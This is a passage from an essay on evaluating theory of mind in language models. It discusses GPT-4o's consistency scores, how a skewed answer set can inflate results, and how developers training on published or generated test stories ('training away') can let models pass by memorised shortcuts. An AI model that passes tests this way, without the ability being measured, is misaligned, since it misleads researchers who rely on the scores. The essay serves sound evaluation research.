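| What GPT-4o inferred | Box and basket | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 77.6% | 81.1% |
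| Desires | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| Both | 55.6% | 88.9% |

Muchovej and colleagues expected a consistent language model to score close to 100%, but that isn't possible in every row. If Jason likes both fruits, for example, no belief gives him a reason to cross the room. Unless the researchers left out the cases with no explanation, a language model whose predictions exactly matched those of a rational-choice model of people could score at most 83% for beliefs and 72% for desires. GPT-4o could exceed the 72% limit in the film story because its predictions there matched the rational-choice model's less closely. The bottom row has no such limit, but its percentages represent only 10 of 18 cases, which is close to chance, and 16 of 18, which is clearly better. GPT-4o was therefore inconsistent in one story and fairly consistent in the other, which is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests.

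The box story is also an example of unbalanced answers. Going to the nearby box is the rational choice in 207 of the 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and contents, so a model could score 85% by always answering "box". GPT-4o's overall score of 87% is only slightly higher, but it hides how sensitive the model's answers were to what Jason believed and wanted. Given that score, its 180 "box" answers mean it was right in 34 of the 36 cases where Jason should cross the room and in 178 of the other 207.

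The check also has a loophole. If a model always predicts "box", whatever Jason believes, then his action carries no information about his belief, and a model that just repeats its starting probabilities is perfectly consistent. Researchers should first confirm that the model's predictions change when Jason's beliefs change. With that addition, the check would be worth repeating on newer models, since GPT-4o is the only one these papers tested.

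### When the test becomes training data

Researchers can turn a good set of versions into a program that generates thousands more. Ullman chose not to publish one in 2023 because he worried that models trained on its output might pass without learning to reason about beliefs. He could already see the principles it would follow, such as varying what characters can see, what others tell them and whom the question is about. In a footnote, he apologised to future researchers because his own paper was probably causing some of the same problem.

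The small models that mastered fourth-order beliefs after training on generated stories suggest that he was right to worry. But training on a generator's output doesn't prove that a model learned only shortcuts, since people also learn from practice problems. To find out whether it did, researchers can test it on kinds of change that the generator never produced.

Hu and colleagues describe a related problem they call *training away*, in which a developer sees that a model fails certain stories and trains it on them, much like adding entries to a lookup table. The model improves on each published set of failures, but its method stays the same. Newly written stories are a useful test only once, because a company may be able to keep whatever researchers send to its servers. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing openly available models, which researchers can keep in a fixed version.

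That advice leaves out the strongest commercial models, which are also hard to keep constant between tests. Kim and colleagues ran the same dated version of GPT-4 on FANToM in June and October, and the share of sets it got completely right fell from 26.6% to 14.8%. Training on the test would have raised the score, so it doesn't explain the drop, but the drop does show that using the same labeled version doesn't guarantee the same result.

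Researchers testing commercial models can keep their stories private or write new ones each time. Nobody else can check private stories, which matters because so many published items have turned out to be faulty. A reasonable compromise is to publish the design and a few examples, let an outside group inspect the rest, and release everything once the results are out. Researchers then need new stories for the next round.

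Holding back a whole kind of change is safer than holding back only some of the stories. The public set might include phone calls and clear plastic, while in the private set Ines finds a note on the desk or sees the move in a mirror. If a model passes every public version but still gives the original story's answer when Ines finds the note, it has probably learned the published changes one by one.

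### What a pass cannot show

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) by the philosopher Ned Block, which Ullman cites, gives the classic argument against inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could pass for an intelligent person within that length, but all the intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers who chose them. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

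A carefully filled-in table of answers about Ines would also get a perfect strict score and even satisfy Bayes' rule. But the table would quickly become too large to build. Forty independent two-way changes to one story produce about a trillion versions, far more than a model could store one by one. Block's machine only had to be possible for him to make his point about what intelligence is, but a complete table is not a serious explanation of how a language model passes a wide range of new stories.

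A more realistic alternative is a patchwork of rules, one for phone calls, another for glass and another for people who leave and come back. Such a patchwork could give the same answers as a belief tracker on every story in the test and different answers on other stories. Each new kind of version makes this less likely, because the patchwork would need another rule that happened to fit. But no number of versions rules it out, and the 5% limit from 60 families doesn't apply to stories unlike the ones in the test.

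A pass also doesn't show how the model uses the belief outside a question-and-answer format. Testing that requires action-based tests, such as the one Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues used in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. GPT-5 did better than people on that test but was less robust when the context changed. Researchers would also have to examine the process that produces the model's answers to show that it reaches them as people do.
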